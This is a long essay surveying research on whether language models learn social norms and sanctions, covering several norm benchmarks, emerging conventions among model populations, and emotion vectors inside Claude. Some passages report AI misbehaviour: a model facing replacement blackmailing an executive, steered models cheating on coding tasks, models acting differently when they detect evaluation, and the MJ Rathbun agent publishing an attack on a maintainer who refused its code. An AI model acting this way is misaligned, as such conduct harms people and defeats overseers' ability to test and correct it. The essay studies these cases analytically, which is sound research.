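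The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. This may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in conduct they find vulgar. If so, a learner who relies on text will know most about the norms that people argue over and least about those they take for granted. Collins gives a similar warning about learning a science from its journals. The models might also have done better with other prompts. Asking in the local language helped a little, although none of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic.

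### Who will object, and how

Under premise 2 of the argument against language models, participants must anticipate sanctions as well as know the rules. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues (2026) studied this anticipation using NormReact, their set of 450 everyday breaches drawn from Reddit, such as wearing a friend's underwear. They asked 871 people how the offender would feel, and how close friends and relatives, acquaintances and strangers would and should react.

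People often expected observers to do nothing. That response made up 22 per cent of their answers about close friends and relatives, 38 per cent about acquaintances and 60 per cent about strangers. The six models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open ones) predicted too much gossip and confrontation. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers *should* do, the models chose less gossip and more confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models also largely failed to predict the shame and guilt that people expected the offender's family and friends to feel.

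Rai and colleagues conclude that current models lack the concept of a conditional preference, because the models treat sanctioning as an automatic response to a breach. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The three larger models and one of the smaller ones shifted towards inaction when the observer was a stranger, as you would expect from someone who knows that the right to object depends on the relationship. Overestimating how often people object is a mistake about frequencies, and Rai and colleagues note that people often make it too.

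The training text may be partly responsible. People probably post about queue-jumping much more often when it starts an argument than when nobody objects. Rai and colleagues mention this possibility, along with post-training that rewards decisive answers and safety policies that favour condemnation. They could not separate these possible causes because all six models had been post-trained.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) studies cases where a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. In one example, set in Brazil, following the cultural norm means putting social connections before the order of the queue. People were often more flexible than models. For instance, models tended to treat public courtesy as binding in cases where people allowed someone to do what was comfortable.

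So models predict sanctions, and if anything they predict too many. This counts against the view that a system without feelings could have no idea how people react to a breach. But the models in NormReact were predicting what would happen to somebody else. A critic can fairly say that premise 2 is about expecting disapproval of one's own next action, and a questionnaire doesn't give the model any such action to take.

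### Arbitrary rules and a silent community

*Reading the Room* used 48 invented or adapted rules that a model was unlikely to have encountered as social norms, such as starting every message with "gramblix", replacing "and" with "drendal" or including a smiley face. Two agents running GPT-5 nano formed a community that followed one of these rules. A newcomer running Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had to answer difficult multiple-choice questions and could improve its answers by reading the other agents' answers. If its last message broke the rule, they replied only "No response", so it lost their help.

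When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, it learned almost nothing and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. A version using a Claude Sonnet model was also largely unable to follow the rules. The newcomer's standing instructions did not mention a rule, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. It may therefore have failed because it did not suspect there was a rule, not because it was unable to find one. That would still be a failure of normative competence, since customers are not told that a shop has an unwritten rule either.

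The researchers then added a "normative module", a second model that edited the newcomer's message before it was sent. One version rewrote the message to resemble the community's transcripts. Others first tried to infer the rule, in some cases by comparing messages that received answers with messages that didn't. All the versions helped, but the results depended heavily on the model. Modules using Gemma 4 31B followed the rules about 69 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 35 per cent for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano.

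The plain rewriting module did best on average, although it never wrote out a rule. With Qwen3 8B, it started messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when the rule required that. Anyone who understood the first rule would find the second just as easy to follow, so the module seems to have been reproducing surface patterns, some of which the underlying model produced more reliably than others.

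To test whether the newcomer could tell a rule from a habit, the researchers gave individual members of the community quirks that nobody enforced. A newcomer who hears one customer hum at a shop counter can work out that humming isn't required, because the shop assistant also serves people who don't hum. The modules mostly failed to make this kind of inference. In one case, the module correctly identified the rule to include a lightning bolt, but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. Overall, the better a module followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied. Paying attention to sanctions reduced the copying a little.

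Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, so the researchers added one. They limited messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave community members habits that used up words, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschoolers copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but the modules kept copying. This often left too little room for the answer or the rule, and both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply, each by more than half with Gemma 4 31B.

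*Reading the Room* concludes that current models imitate behaviour without working out what the community enforces. That is a fair description of the models in these modules, but it may not hold for stronger models acting for themselves. All the models were small or medium-sized, and a module that rewrites another model's messages is an unusual newcomer.

### A café with hidden rules

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in a simulated world with visible sanctions. The newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a café, alongside several scripted agents with their own errands. It has to reach a counter, a seat or another destination and then leave. A single hidden norm, from a set of 50, applies to every agent. Some norms close a door or reserve seats for agents of one colour, and some allow movement only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen concern the shape of the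 queue, which may be bent, zigzag or stepped. An agent that breaks the norm can still complete its move, but a red cross appears on it for one turn.

1. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it sees the scene, chooses a move, and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.
2. Li and colleagues carry its last written belief into the tests, where it can no longer revise that belief.
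3. The newcomer does three new errands in the café and three in a different setting, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm.
4. An errand counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes it without a single breach.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café (%) | Joint success in a new setting (%) | Queue norms only, in the café (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
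| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 91.7 |
| Best person on each norm (25 norms) | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four small open models scored 4 per cent or less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these scores are from an earlier generation of models.

Li and colleagues report only the best human score for each norm, because they wanted to show that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people attempted two norms each, which is about four people per norm. The average person may have done much worse, so the table doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is worse at these tasks than people in general.

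Supplying the norm improved GPT-5.6 Sol's result in the café by 46.7 points, leaving it 9.3 points short of a perfect score. It therefore had more trouble finding the norm than following it. This gives some support to the view that models can only repeat rules that someone has put into words. But Claude Opus 5 completed more than half of its errands without a breach, even though nobody had told it the norms. It did nearly as well in unfamiliar settings, so it can't just have memorised safe routes through the café.

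The models' beliefs improved most after sanctions on themselves, less after sanctions on others, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a red cross. The model kept its belief until step 96, when it received a sanction itself. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a combination of that and their own mistakes.

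Even models that learned the norms well inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 worked out the rules of a queue that bent to the left, including where to join it and when to step forward, but also wrongly inferred that people had to leave by a certain route and stay out of areas around the line. Across all 50 norms, 43 per cent of the rules in its final beliefs were spurious. A person with such beliefs would be fussy but mostly inoffensive, since following imaginary rules seldom means breaking real ones.

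These stronger models copied habits less indiscriminately than the modules in *Reading the Room* had. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it invented rules about queuing and right of way to explain the pauses. Indiscriminate copying doesn't seem to be a fixed feature of language models, though the test was easy because the model had already handled all eight norms perfectly.

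### Whether the trouble lies in the rules or the sanctions

A newcomer to the café must infer a hidden rule from a limited number of examples, which is difficult even when nobody else is involved. It must also recognise that a red cross is other people's judgement of a particular act. If only inferring the rule is hard, NormGym mostly tests general reasoning, and low scores are little evidence about social understanding.

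Li and colleagues compare NormGym with ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark in which AI agents must discover the hidden rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting, with no community to watch and no sanctions. If inferring rules is the main obstacle in NormGym, a model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 should also do well in the café. A model that mastered ARC-AGI-3 but still struggled in the café would probably have some trouble with the sanctions as well.

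Sanctions on oneself and on others have different effects, which suggests that the models face an obstacle besides weak inference. A red cross on the customer in front carries the same information about the norm as one on the newcomer, so a learner whose only weakness was inference should gain about as much from either. The models may have trouble treating what happens to others as evidence about what they themselves are allowed to do.

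The pattern could also come from the experimental set-up. The prompt and the record of earlier steps both mentioned sanctions on the newcomer in words, while sanctions on others appeared as marks in a picture of the café. A model that reads text better than pictures would show the same pattern without any social weakness. Li and colleagues could test this by describing every sanction in words. They could also keep the same norms but replace the other agents with coloured blocks that flash when they land on a forbidden square. If models learned as little from the blocks as from the customers, the difficulty would not be social.

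Whatever the explanation, models learned most from sanctions on themselves, although each sanction was a red mark, a sentence of text and a lower score. People also tend to remember their own embarrassments. But if models feel nothing, a sanction can teach its recipient more than it teaches others without the hurt that might seem to make embarrassment instructive.

### Taking a hint in a group chat

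Real sanctions are rarely as clear as a red cross. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed each model as a newcomer in simulated group chats where the other members, also language models, followed a norm they never stated. For example, a group of students might respond to bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy. The newcomer could send a message, react to one or stay silent. When it broke the norm, the others might tell it so, ignore it or make fun of it.

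Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often the newcomer backed down within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7 per cent. The other four models ranged from 71.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B to 57.6 per cent for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across all the models, the newcomer backed down 80.4 per cent of the time after an explicit complaint, but only 61.4 per cent after mocking imitation. This gap is better evidence than NormGym's that reading sanctions is a separate difficulty.

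A newcomer that backs down hasn't necessarily learned the norm, because developers train models to be agreeable and such a model may apologise to anyone who sounds annoyed. In the group that jokes about bad results, an earnest apology might even be another breach. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also measured whether newcomers that had seen more examples of the norm before their first breach committed fewer breaches afterwards. The rank correlation between examples seen and later breaches was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and indistinguishable from zero for the other four models.

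The two stronger models probably learned something from watching examples, though a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in their behaviour unexplained. A negative correlation could also arise without any such learning, because if a norm is easy, a newcomer will see many examples before it first slips and will also slip less often later. But this would presumably affect all six models, and four of them showed no such correlation.

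The models' default habits also interfered with compliance. Jacniacki and Bilski paired opposite norms, such as one group expecting first names and another expecting titles. The models complied with the informal norm 99.3 per cent of the time and with the formal one only 64.3 per cent. A model that is casual everywhere will fit into a casual group without adapting to it, so testing only that group would have suggested a sensitivity to local norms that the models didn't have. It is easy to make a similar mistake about a polite visitor from abroad.

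### Conventions that models form among themselves

In the experiments described so far, others had already established the norm. Those who think understanding a norm requires feeling pressure to follow it can therefore object that models only draw on practices started by creatures with feelings. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether a population of models could start a convention from nothing.

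They used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In most runs there were 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. The program repeatedly picked two of them at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters. At first a pair had about one chance in ten of matching, for an average payoff of

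$$0.1\times 100-0.9\times 50=-35.$$

A population that always used the same letter would earn 100 every time, but nobody rewarded the agents for agreement across the population.

Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from. All four models are now old, but their age does little to weaken the result because they succeeded.

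Some letters were more likely than others to become the convention, even when individual agents had no preference. In a game with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third encounter it chose M about 56 per cent of the time, because it responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. Such small asymmetries grew as the agents interacted, producing a bias that testing each agent alone would have missed.

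Flint Ashery and colleagues next added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. It took between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. The lowest figure came from a population of 48, where 2 per cent is one agent. One such agent could hardly have changed the convention by itself, since the other 47 seldom met it. The population was probably already close to abandoning the weaker letter, as Llama 3.1 populations did without any such agents.

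Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models in the study may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a player who knows the game still doesn't know which letter to choose. They also asked models whom they thought they were playing, and every answer was a single opponent. A player who believed that would do best to stick to the first letter that worked, but if every agent had done so, the population would not have converged.

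The reply is convincing about convergence. Recognising a coordination problem would not be cheating, since Lewis's participants also know that they are in one. If models have neither embarrassment nor guilt, the experiment shows that a convention can start without them at the time. The objection has more force against the broader conclusion that creatures without feelings would have invented coordination by themselves. The experiment can't show that, because the models were trained on a great deal of text by people who coordinate, and the experimenters supplied the encounters, the letters and the reward.

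It is also debatable whether the agents had a convention in Lewis's sense. He required common knowledge throughout the population, but these agents didn't know there was a population. Millikan's account fits better, because the agents reproduced a pattern through the weight of precedent. The model was prompted to predict a player's next move, and the program entered the prediction as that player's move. This closely resembles the pattern-completion theory, in which a person's prediction of what she would do becomes what she does.

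A later study, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), replaces the live models in the game with lists of probabilities, taken from four models, that give the chance of each word after each possible recent history. These lists closely reproduce the behaviour of the original populations. A list of probabilities doesn't understand a convention, so success in this game is no evidence of understanding. This doesn't show that the models are only such lists. The result does support the claim that a convention can form and last without any sense of obligation.

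### Why a perfect score would not show acceptance

Suppose that a future model scores 100 per cent on NormGym. It would have the normative competence that *Reading the Room* describes, at least for norms as simple as these. It might still be Holmes's bad man. The system prompt tells the newcomer about rewards and penalties, which are 10 points for each of its two goals, a loss of 0.1 for each step and a loss of 20 for each breach. Breaking the norm to save $n$ steps pays only if

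$$0.1n>20,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>200,$$

and a test ends after 100 steps. A newcomer who cared about nothing but points would therefore keep every norm it discovered. The newcomers in *Reading the Room* and the agents in the naming game also gained by conforming.

Holmes's bad man follows a rule only to avoid the penalty, so he stops when no one enforces it. Li and colleagues could test whether the newcomer in their café does the same by removing the penalty after the learning phase and telling the newcomer it is gone. If the newcomer kept queuing in a zigzag, at some disadvantage to itself, it would be doing part of what Hart meant by accepting a rule.

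Accepting a norm also involves criticising other people's breaches of it, which the newcomer in NormGym can't do because it can only move in four directions or wait. In SCENE the newcomer can send messages, but the other members broke their own norm in only 2.1 per cent of the chats, and Jacniacki and Bilski didn't score how the newcomer responded. The children who corrected the puppet Max saw someone break a norm and had a chance to protest. An experimenter could easily give a model the same opportunity by having a scripted customer push in and seeing whether the newcomer objects when it gains nothing by objecting.

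Li and colleagues came closest to this when they trained a small model both to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm and to choose permissible moves of its own. Its joint success on norms that were new to it rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, more than after either kind of training alone. Practice in judging others may therefore help a learner to comply. But the training rewarded correct judgements, which a model can make without caring whether anyone breaks the norm.

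Guala and Mittone's experiment with red and blue buttons could also be run on models, with letters in place of colours. If agents with a shared history resisted the temptation to switch more often than agents without one, the convention would have some force for them beyond the points. Post-training might have made the models reluctant to harm anyone, with or without a shared history, so the difference between the two groups would matter more than the number that resisted.

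None of these changes would show whether a model feels pressure to follow a norm. NormReact includes questions about shame and embarrassment, but they concern James, a character who has borrowed his friend's underwear. A model could predict his embarrassment correctly without being able to feel embarrassed itself. Asking the model about its own feelings would help little, because it learned to talk from people who often say they are embarrassed.

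## Whether artificial agents can be bound, sanctioned and given institutional roles

Behavioural tests do not settle whether a language model has anything that functions as commitment does in a person. Training is one place to look, because developers use it to reward some outputs and penalise others. If these rewards and penalties count as sanctions, every finished model has already received many.

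### Whether training punishes a model or only changes it

Suppose developers are training a booking agent that can either wait in a queue or push in. It waits with probability $p$. Raters give it a score of $r_w$ when it waits and $r_b$ when it pushes in. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an algorithm then adjusts the agent's log-odds of waiting, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and

$$\text{average change in } z=\alpha\,p(1-p)(r_w-r_b),$$

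where $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. Let $p$ be 0.6 and $\alpha$ be 1. A rater who gives −1 for pushing in and nothing for waiting raises $z$ by 0.24 on average, and a change of that size takes $p$ to about 0.66. A rater who gives +1 for waiting and nothing for pushing in has exactly the same average effect.

The arithmetic of training on raters' scores doesn't distinguish blame from praise. Similarly, a £60 fine and a £60 parking fee take the same amount from a driver, but only the fine is for doing wrong, and the driver can admit or dispute the wrongdoing. An agent can do neither in this kind of training because it never receives its score as input. A rater who marks down queue-jumping does penalise a breach, so the score is a sanction in the broad sense, but it affects the agent only by changing what it does later.

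A complaint in conversation is different because it reaches the model as words about a particular act. The model can concede the point, offer an excuse or deny that the rule applies. Developers trained the model to do this, but that doesn't settle what kind of ability it is, since parents also teach children good manners partly by rewarding them.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) makes a similar point about dogs. He credits a dog with a limited commitment if it has learned from rewards and scoldings to leave the food on the table alone and keeps doing so under considerable temptation. He doesn't think anyone should resent a dog that gives in. Experiments have found that dogs that have done nothing wrong still look guilty when they expect a scolding, so the look is weak evidence for some owners' claim that the dog knows it has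 done wrong. A model's apology may be no better as evidence that the model knows it has done wrong.

### A commitment measured by what breaks it

Fleig-Goldstein wants a test of commitment that doesn't require finding beliefs or feelings inside a system, which he thinks nobody can yet do reliably. Someone can be committed to a rule and still break it, so he looks at how a system responds when keeping to the rule gets harder or easier. A system has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if, when its constraints change, it adjusts its strategy to do as well as its remaining constraints allow. A constraint is any material fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as hunger, a small memory or a misleading sentence in a prompt.

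A tester would proceed as follows.

1. Choose a goal with an observable measure of success, such as eating no animal products.
2. Change one of the system's constraints.
3. See whether the system adapts and keeps to the goal as well as it now can.
4. Record the constraints under which it fails. These are the bounds of its commitment.

Fleig-Goldstein's main example is a set of vegans.

| | Nothing else to eat and very hungry | Refusing would be impolite | Starving on a desert island |
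|---|---|---|---|
| First vegan | eats meat | eats meat | eats meat |
| Second vegan | refuses | refuses | eats insects |
| Third vegan | refuses | refuses | refuses |

If $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ are the sets of constraints under which each of them fails, then

$$B_3\subsetneq B_2\subsetneq B_1,$$

and a smaller set means a stronger commitment. The third vegan has no bounds in the table at all. The method doesn't rank everyone, however. If one person gives in only to hunger and another only to politeness, neither set contains the other, and Fleig-Goldstein declines to say which of them is more committed.

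Two starving vegans on the island might both eat insects, one believing it is wrong and the other believing the rule has an exception for survival. They behave alike until someone changes a constraint that affects only one of them. For example, a drug that increased grit might help the first hold out, but it would make no difference to the second, who is already doing what his rule allows.

Fleig-Goldstein applies the test to two old language models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often agree and apologise for having said 6, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. He takes GPT-4's resistance as a sign of a real but limited commitment to norms of reasoning, because the false correction makes it harder to stay accurate. But GPT-4 may just have had a stronger habit of saying 6, and on his own account a habit isn't a commitment. A better test would increase the pressure gradually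 and look for a change of method, such as checking the sum another way.

Fleig-Goldstein's account of failure is more useful for the question of responsibility. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket but keeps his licence, and one who keeps driving drunk should lose it. They differ roughly in how far each could have improved. His example of the worst kind of failure in a machine is an image generator that puts an elephant in a room that should have none, apologises, and then draws another. He thinks a system that can't correct a mistake after somebody points it out isn't competent enough to blame.

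The criterion is very permissive. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster which ordered its own bread would be committed to making toast, and that a stream which finds a way round a rock might have a weak commitment to flowing downhill, but he replies that weak commitments don't make anything responsible. A more serious problem is that the criterion measures persistence towards a goal, and someone can persist in following a rule for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. He allows that a machine which recycled only to win people's trust would still have a bounded commitment to recycling. By the same reasoning, Holmes's bad man is committed to legal parking for as long as a traffic warden is on duty. For Hart, such a person does not accept the rule.

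### Representations of emotion inside a model

Felt pressure can be studied partly through its effects. A feeling such as embarrassment changes what people do, and researchers can look inside a language model for states with similar effects. *When emotion descriptors fail* reports that Wang and others, in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, mapped the components of language models that produce emotional expression.

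The most detailed study is by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 words for emotions, including "calm", "guilty" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word, about a character who felt that emotion, and recorded the network's internal activity as it processed them. If $\bar h_e$ is the average activity for emotion $e$ and $\bar h$ is the average across all the emotions, the vector for that emotion is essentially

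$$v_e=\bar h_e-\bar h.$$

They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The remaining vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the vectors' activity.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted them while the model worked, a technique called steering. In one test the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it equally towards "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered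 strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it. The wording of some of the transcripts showed no sign of desperation.

The result closest to felt pressure came when Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed the model's vector for "nervous". The model blackmailed more often, and it expressed few of the moral reservations that it otherwise expressed even when it went ahead. This looks a little like a person losing the unease that holds other people back. But the desperation vector pushed the model towards breaking rules, so states of this kind, like human emotions, don't reliably support conformity.

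Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and say they don't imply subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that even this term is too strong. They argue that emotions interpret a situation and reorganise how someone responds to it. A frightened person's attention narrows, her decisions speed up and her body prepares to act, for as long as the episode lasts. They find no such reorganisation in Claude, where an emotion vector affects the next words much as any other feature of the context does. They also point out that human emotions vary in the brain between occasions, so a single consistent vector for fear looks more like the concept of fear than like fear itself.

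The second point is weaker than the first, because the averaging method produces one vector for each word however much the 1,200 stories differ. Steering also sometimes changed more than the wording. When strongly steered towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed the leverage it needed for blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as anger disrupting its planning. However, the experimenters had to keep adding the vector, and they found no persistent activity that amounts to the assistant having its own emotional state. The same vectors also track the feelings of characters in a story. The model can keep track of a character's mood by looking back at earlier text, which doesn't require it to stay in that mood itself.

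*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering can't settle the matter, since a concept used to predict text will also affect the text. Evidence of emotion in the agent itself would have to track the agent's own history and circumstances in ways not fully explained by human emotion concepts from the training text. One observation comes close to this, in which the "desperate" vector became active during a long programming session when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its allowance. The token use was a fact about the model's own situation, but anyone who had read about people running out of time could have associated it with desperation.

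If felt pressure matters because it changes what people do, models may have something that plays part of its role. Steering experiments offer no evidence either way about whether models feel such pressure, so they cannot settle the question if the feeling itself is what matters. Researchers could study the effect on behaviour further by suppressing the vectors for guilt or embarrassment in a model waiting in a simulated queue. If the model then began to jump the queue, its conformity would depend on something that works like felt pressure.

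### Conduct when nobody seems to be watching

In Plato's story, Gyges wears a ring that makes him invisible, and Plato asks whether anyone who owned such a ring would stay honest. The ring is a good test of acceptance because it removes the sanction but leaves the rule in place. Someone who only fears the penalty no longer has a reason to comply, but someone who treats the rule as a standard still does. In Fleig-Goldstein's terms, "nobody will find out" is one more constraint that may or may not break a commitment.

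The test works only if the person believes in the ring. The driver in the earlier parking example broke the rule once his chance of a ticket fell below one in six, and watching him while he thought the chance was one in two would not have revealed this. Models are hard to test this way because they often recognise tests. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail experiment, because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail anyone in that scenario. They cite the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. System cards for newer models also describe signs that the models know when they are being evaluated.

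This awareness greatly reduces what a passed test is worth. Suppose half of all models accept a rule, and the other half keep it only when they suspect a test. If the second kind recognise the test nine times out of ten and break the rule whenever they don't, the probability that a model which passes accepts the rule is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.9}\approx 0.53.$$

The tester's estimate started at 50 per cent and has barely changed. If those models recognised only one test in ten, a pass would raise it to about 91 per cent.

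Training gives some reason to worry about the second kind. Raters and scoring programs can reward only conduct that they see, so a model's training record can't show whether it learned the rule "wait your turn" or the rule "wait your turn when someone may be checking." In the same way, the answers Wittgenstein's pupil gave up to 1000 couldn't show which rule he was following. The model may still have learned the first rule, just as most children who learn manners from watchful parents stay polite when alone.

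Good conduct in real work would be better evidence, if developers could check it afterwards without giving the model reason to expect a check. This would rule out fear of penalties, but the model might still be acting from habit, like Hart's Saturday filmgoers. To show acceptance, it would also have to treat lapses as faults, including its own.

### An agent whose code was refused

Someone may accept a rule and still lack the standing to act under it. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform that lets people give an agent a personality and goals and leave it to work online. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, refused the change. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) reports that the project had just adopted a rule requiring every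 contribution to have a human contact who can take responsibility for it.

The agent published an attack on Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had closed its request "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything". The agent had also searched his past contributions and public profiles, and used them to portray him as an insecure man protecting his influence. Shambaugh wrote on his site, The Shamblog, that it was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

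The agent did some of what Hart meant by accepting a rule. It appealed to a standard, that maintainers should judge code on its merits, and criticised someone for falling short of it. In effect, it tried to sanction a human. It later apologised, according to Matt's *Misaligned PRs*. But it seems to have missed why the project had the rule. Shambaugh, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), says that the human must be able to show that they understand the changes, because a flood of poor machine-written code was straining the reviewers. Good code from an agent doesn't meet that need if nobody will be there to explain it when it fails. The agent had also answered a request marked "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) notes. Projects often reserve such tasks for newcomers to learn on, in which case correct code isn't the tasks' only purpose.

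It is unclear how much of this the agent did by itself. Its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he apologised but said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared. Nobody else can easily check this. If it is true, the person best placed to answer for the attack did not make it, and he remains anonymous. This makes the maintainers' rule look quite sensible. It required only a person they could question, and did not depend on whether an agent can understand code.

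### A company that had to answer for its chatbot

A German court reached a similar result where the owner was easy to find. A chatbot on a cosmetic surgery company's website told people that the firm's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they didn't hold. A consumer organisation sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claim. The company had already switched the chatbot off but had refused to give a formal undertaking.

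Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, describes a German ruling under the law against unfair competition that held a company liable for its chatbot's statements because the chatbot was part of its business organisation and not a third party. The company would be liable even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate information. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the judgment isn't final. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision that also refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they may still dispute whether they could have foreseen the harm.

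The ruling holds the company to its chatbot's false statement, much as an auctioneer holds a buyer to a bid placed by the buyer's program. A user who relied on the statement can now hold the company responsible, which removes the worst consequence of relying on a speaker that can't be held to its words. Butlin and Viebahn could accept all of this, because the court did not need to decide whether the chatbot itself had asserted anything. The solution also requires a company to sue, whereas Shambaugh had only an anonymous apology.

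### Whether a machine could hold an office

An official does more than produce statements for which someone else is liable. In Hart's theory, a legal system exists only if its officials accept its secondary rules, which govern how people make, change, recognise and apply the other rules. Knowlton argues in *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials* that machines can't accept rules in this way, because doing so means taking what Hart called the internal point of view, which includes self-criticism. On Knowlton's account, self-criticism requires reflecting on one's own conduct, and a machine can't reflect on why it went wrong, even if it can register that it did.

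Knowlton gives the example of a machine legislature programmed to monitor the public, record which departures from normal behaviour meet hostile reactions, and turn the strongest patterns into law. Like Hart's observer at the traffic lights, it would miss people's reasons for following rules. It would also enact any prejudice that people enforced with enough hostility, such as a rule that shops serve the rich first.

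This is a convincing case against government by correlation, but language models learn from people's stated reasons as well as their reactions. The claim about reflection is also harder to defend than it was for earlier machines, since a current model can often explain what was wrong with its answer and revise it. Knowlton cites Brian Sheppard's version of the argument, that acknowledging a reason requires the ability to weigh it against others and sometimes to disregard it. A model can at least appear to do that when it writes a judgment. The earlier question of whether it would keep doing so if it thought nobody would review its decisions matters more here, because more is at stake.

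Knowlton considers counting the programmers as officials too, and replies that this only brings humans back in as officials. That seems right, and in practice such a system may include human officials. Hart's theory requires somebody to accept the rule of recognition. Human judges could meet that condition by accepting the rule, even if machines drafted or decided routine cases under them. If no human officials were left and the machines merely behaved as if they accepted the rules, there might be no legal system on Hart's theory, however orderly the results.

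Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates this kind of worry from accuracy, bias and transparency, which he calls "easy" problems because people can imagine what a solution would look like. The hard problem is whether law made by a machine could have the authority of human law even if its reasoning were flawless. The authority of law may depend on people having deliberated about it, whereas a successful operation is acceptable whoever performs it. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said that he had put a paragraph by ChatGPT into a judgment. He already knew the answer and adopted the text as his own, so its authority came from him. Avery also cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine writes it. This objection may last or may fade as people get used to machine-written law.

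### Personhood as a bundle that people can divide

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, the pattern-completion theorists Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) hold that an entity is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to treat it as having certain rights and responsibilities. They think it is a mistake to ask what a machine must be like inside before it can have a status. The rights and responsibilities form a bundle, and a community can assign some of them without the rest. It might make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

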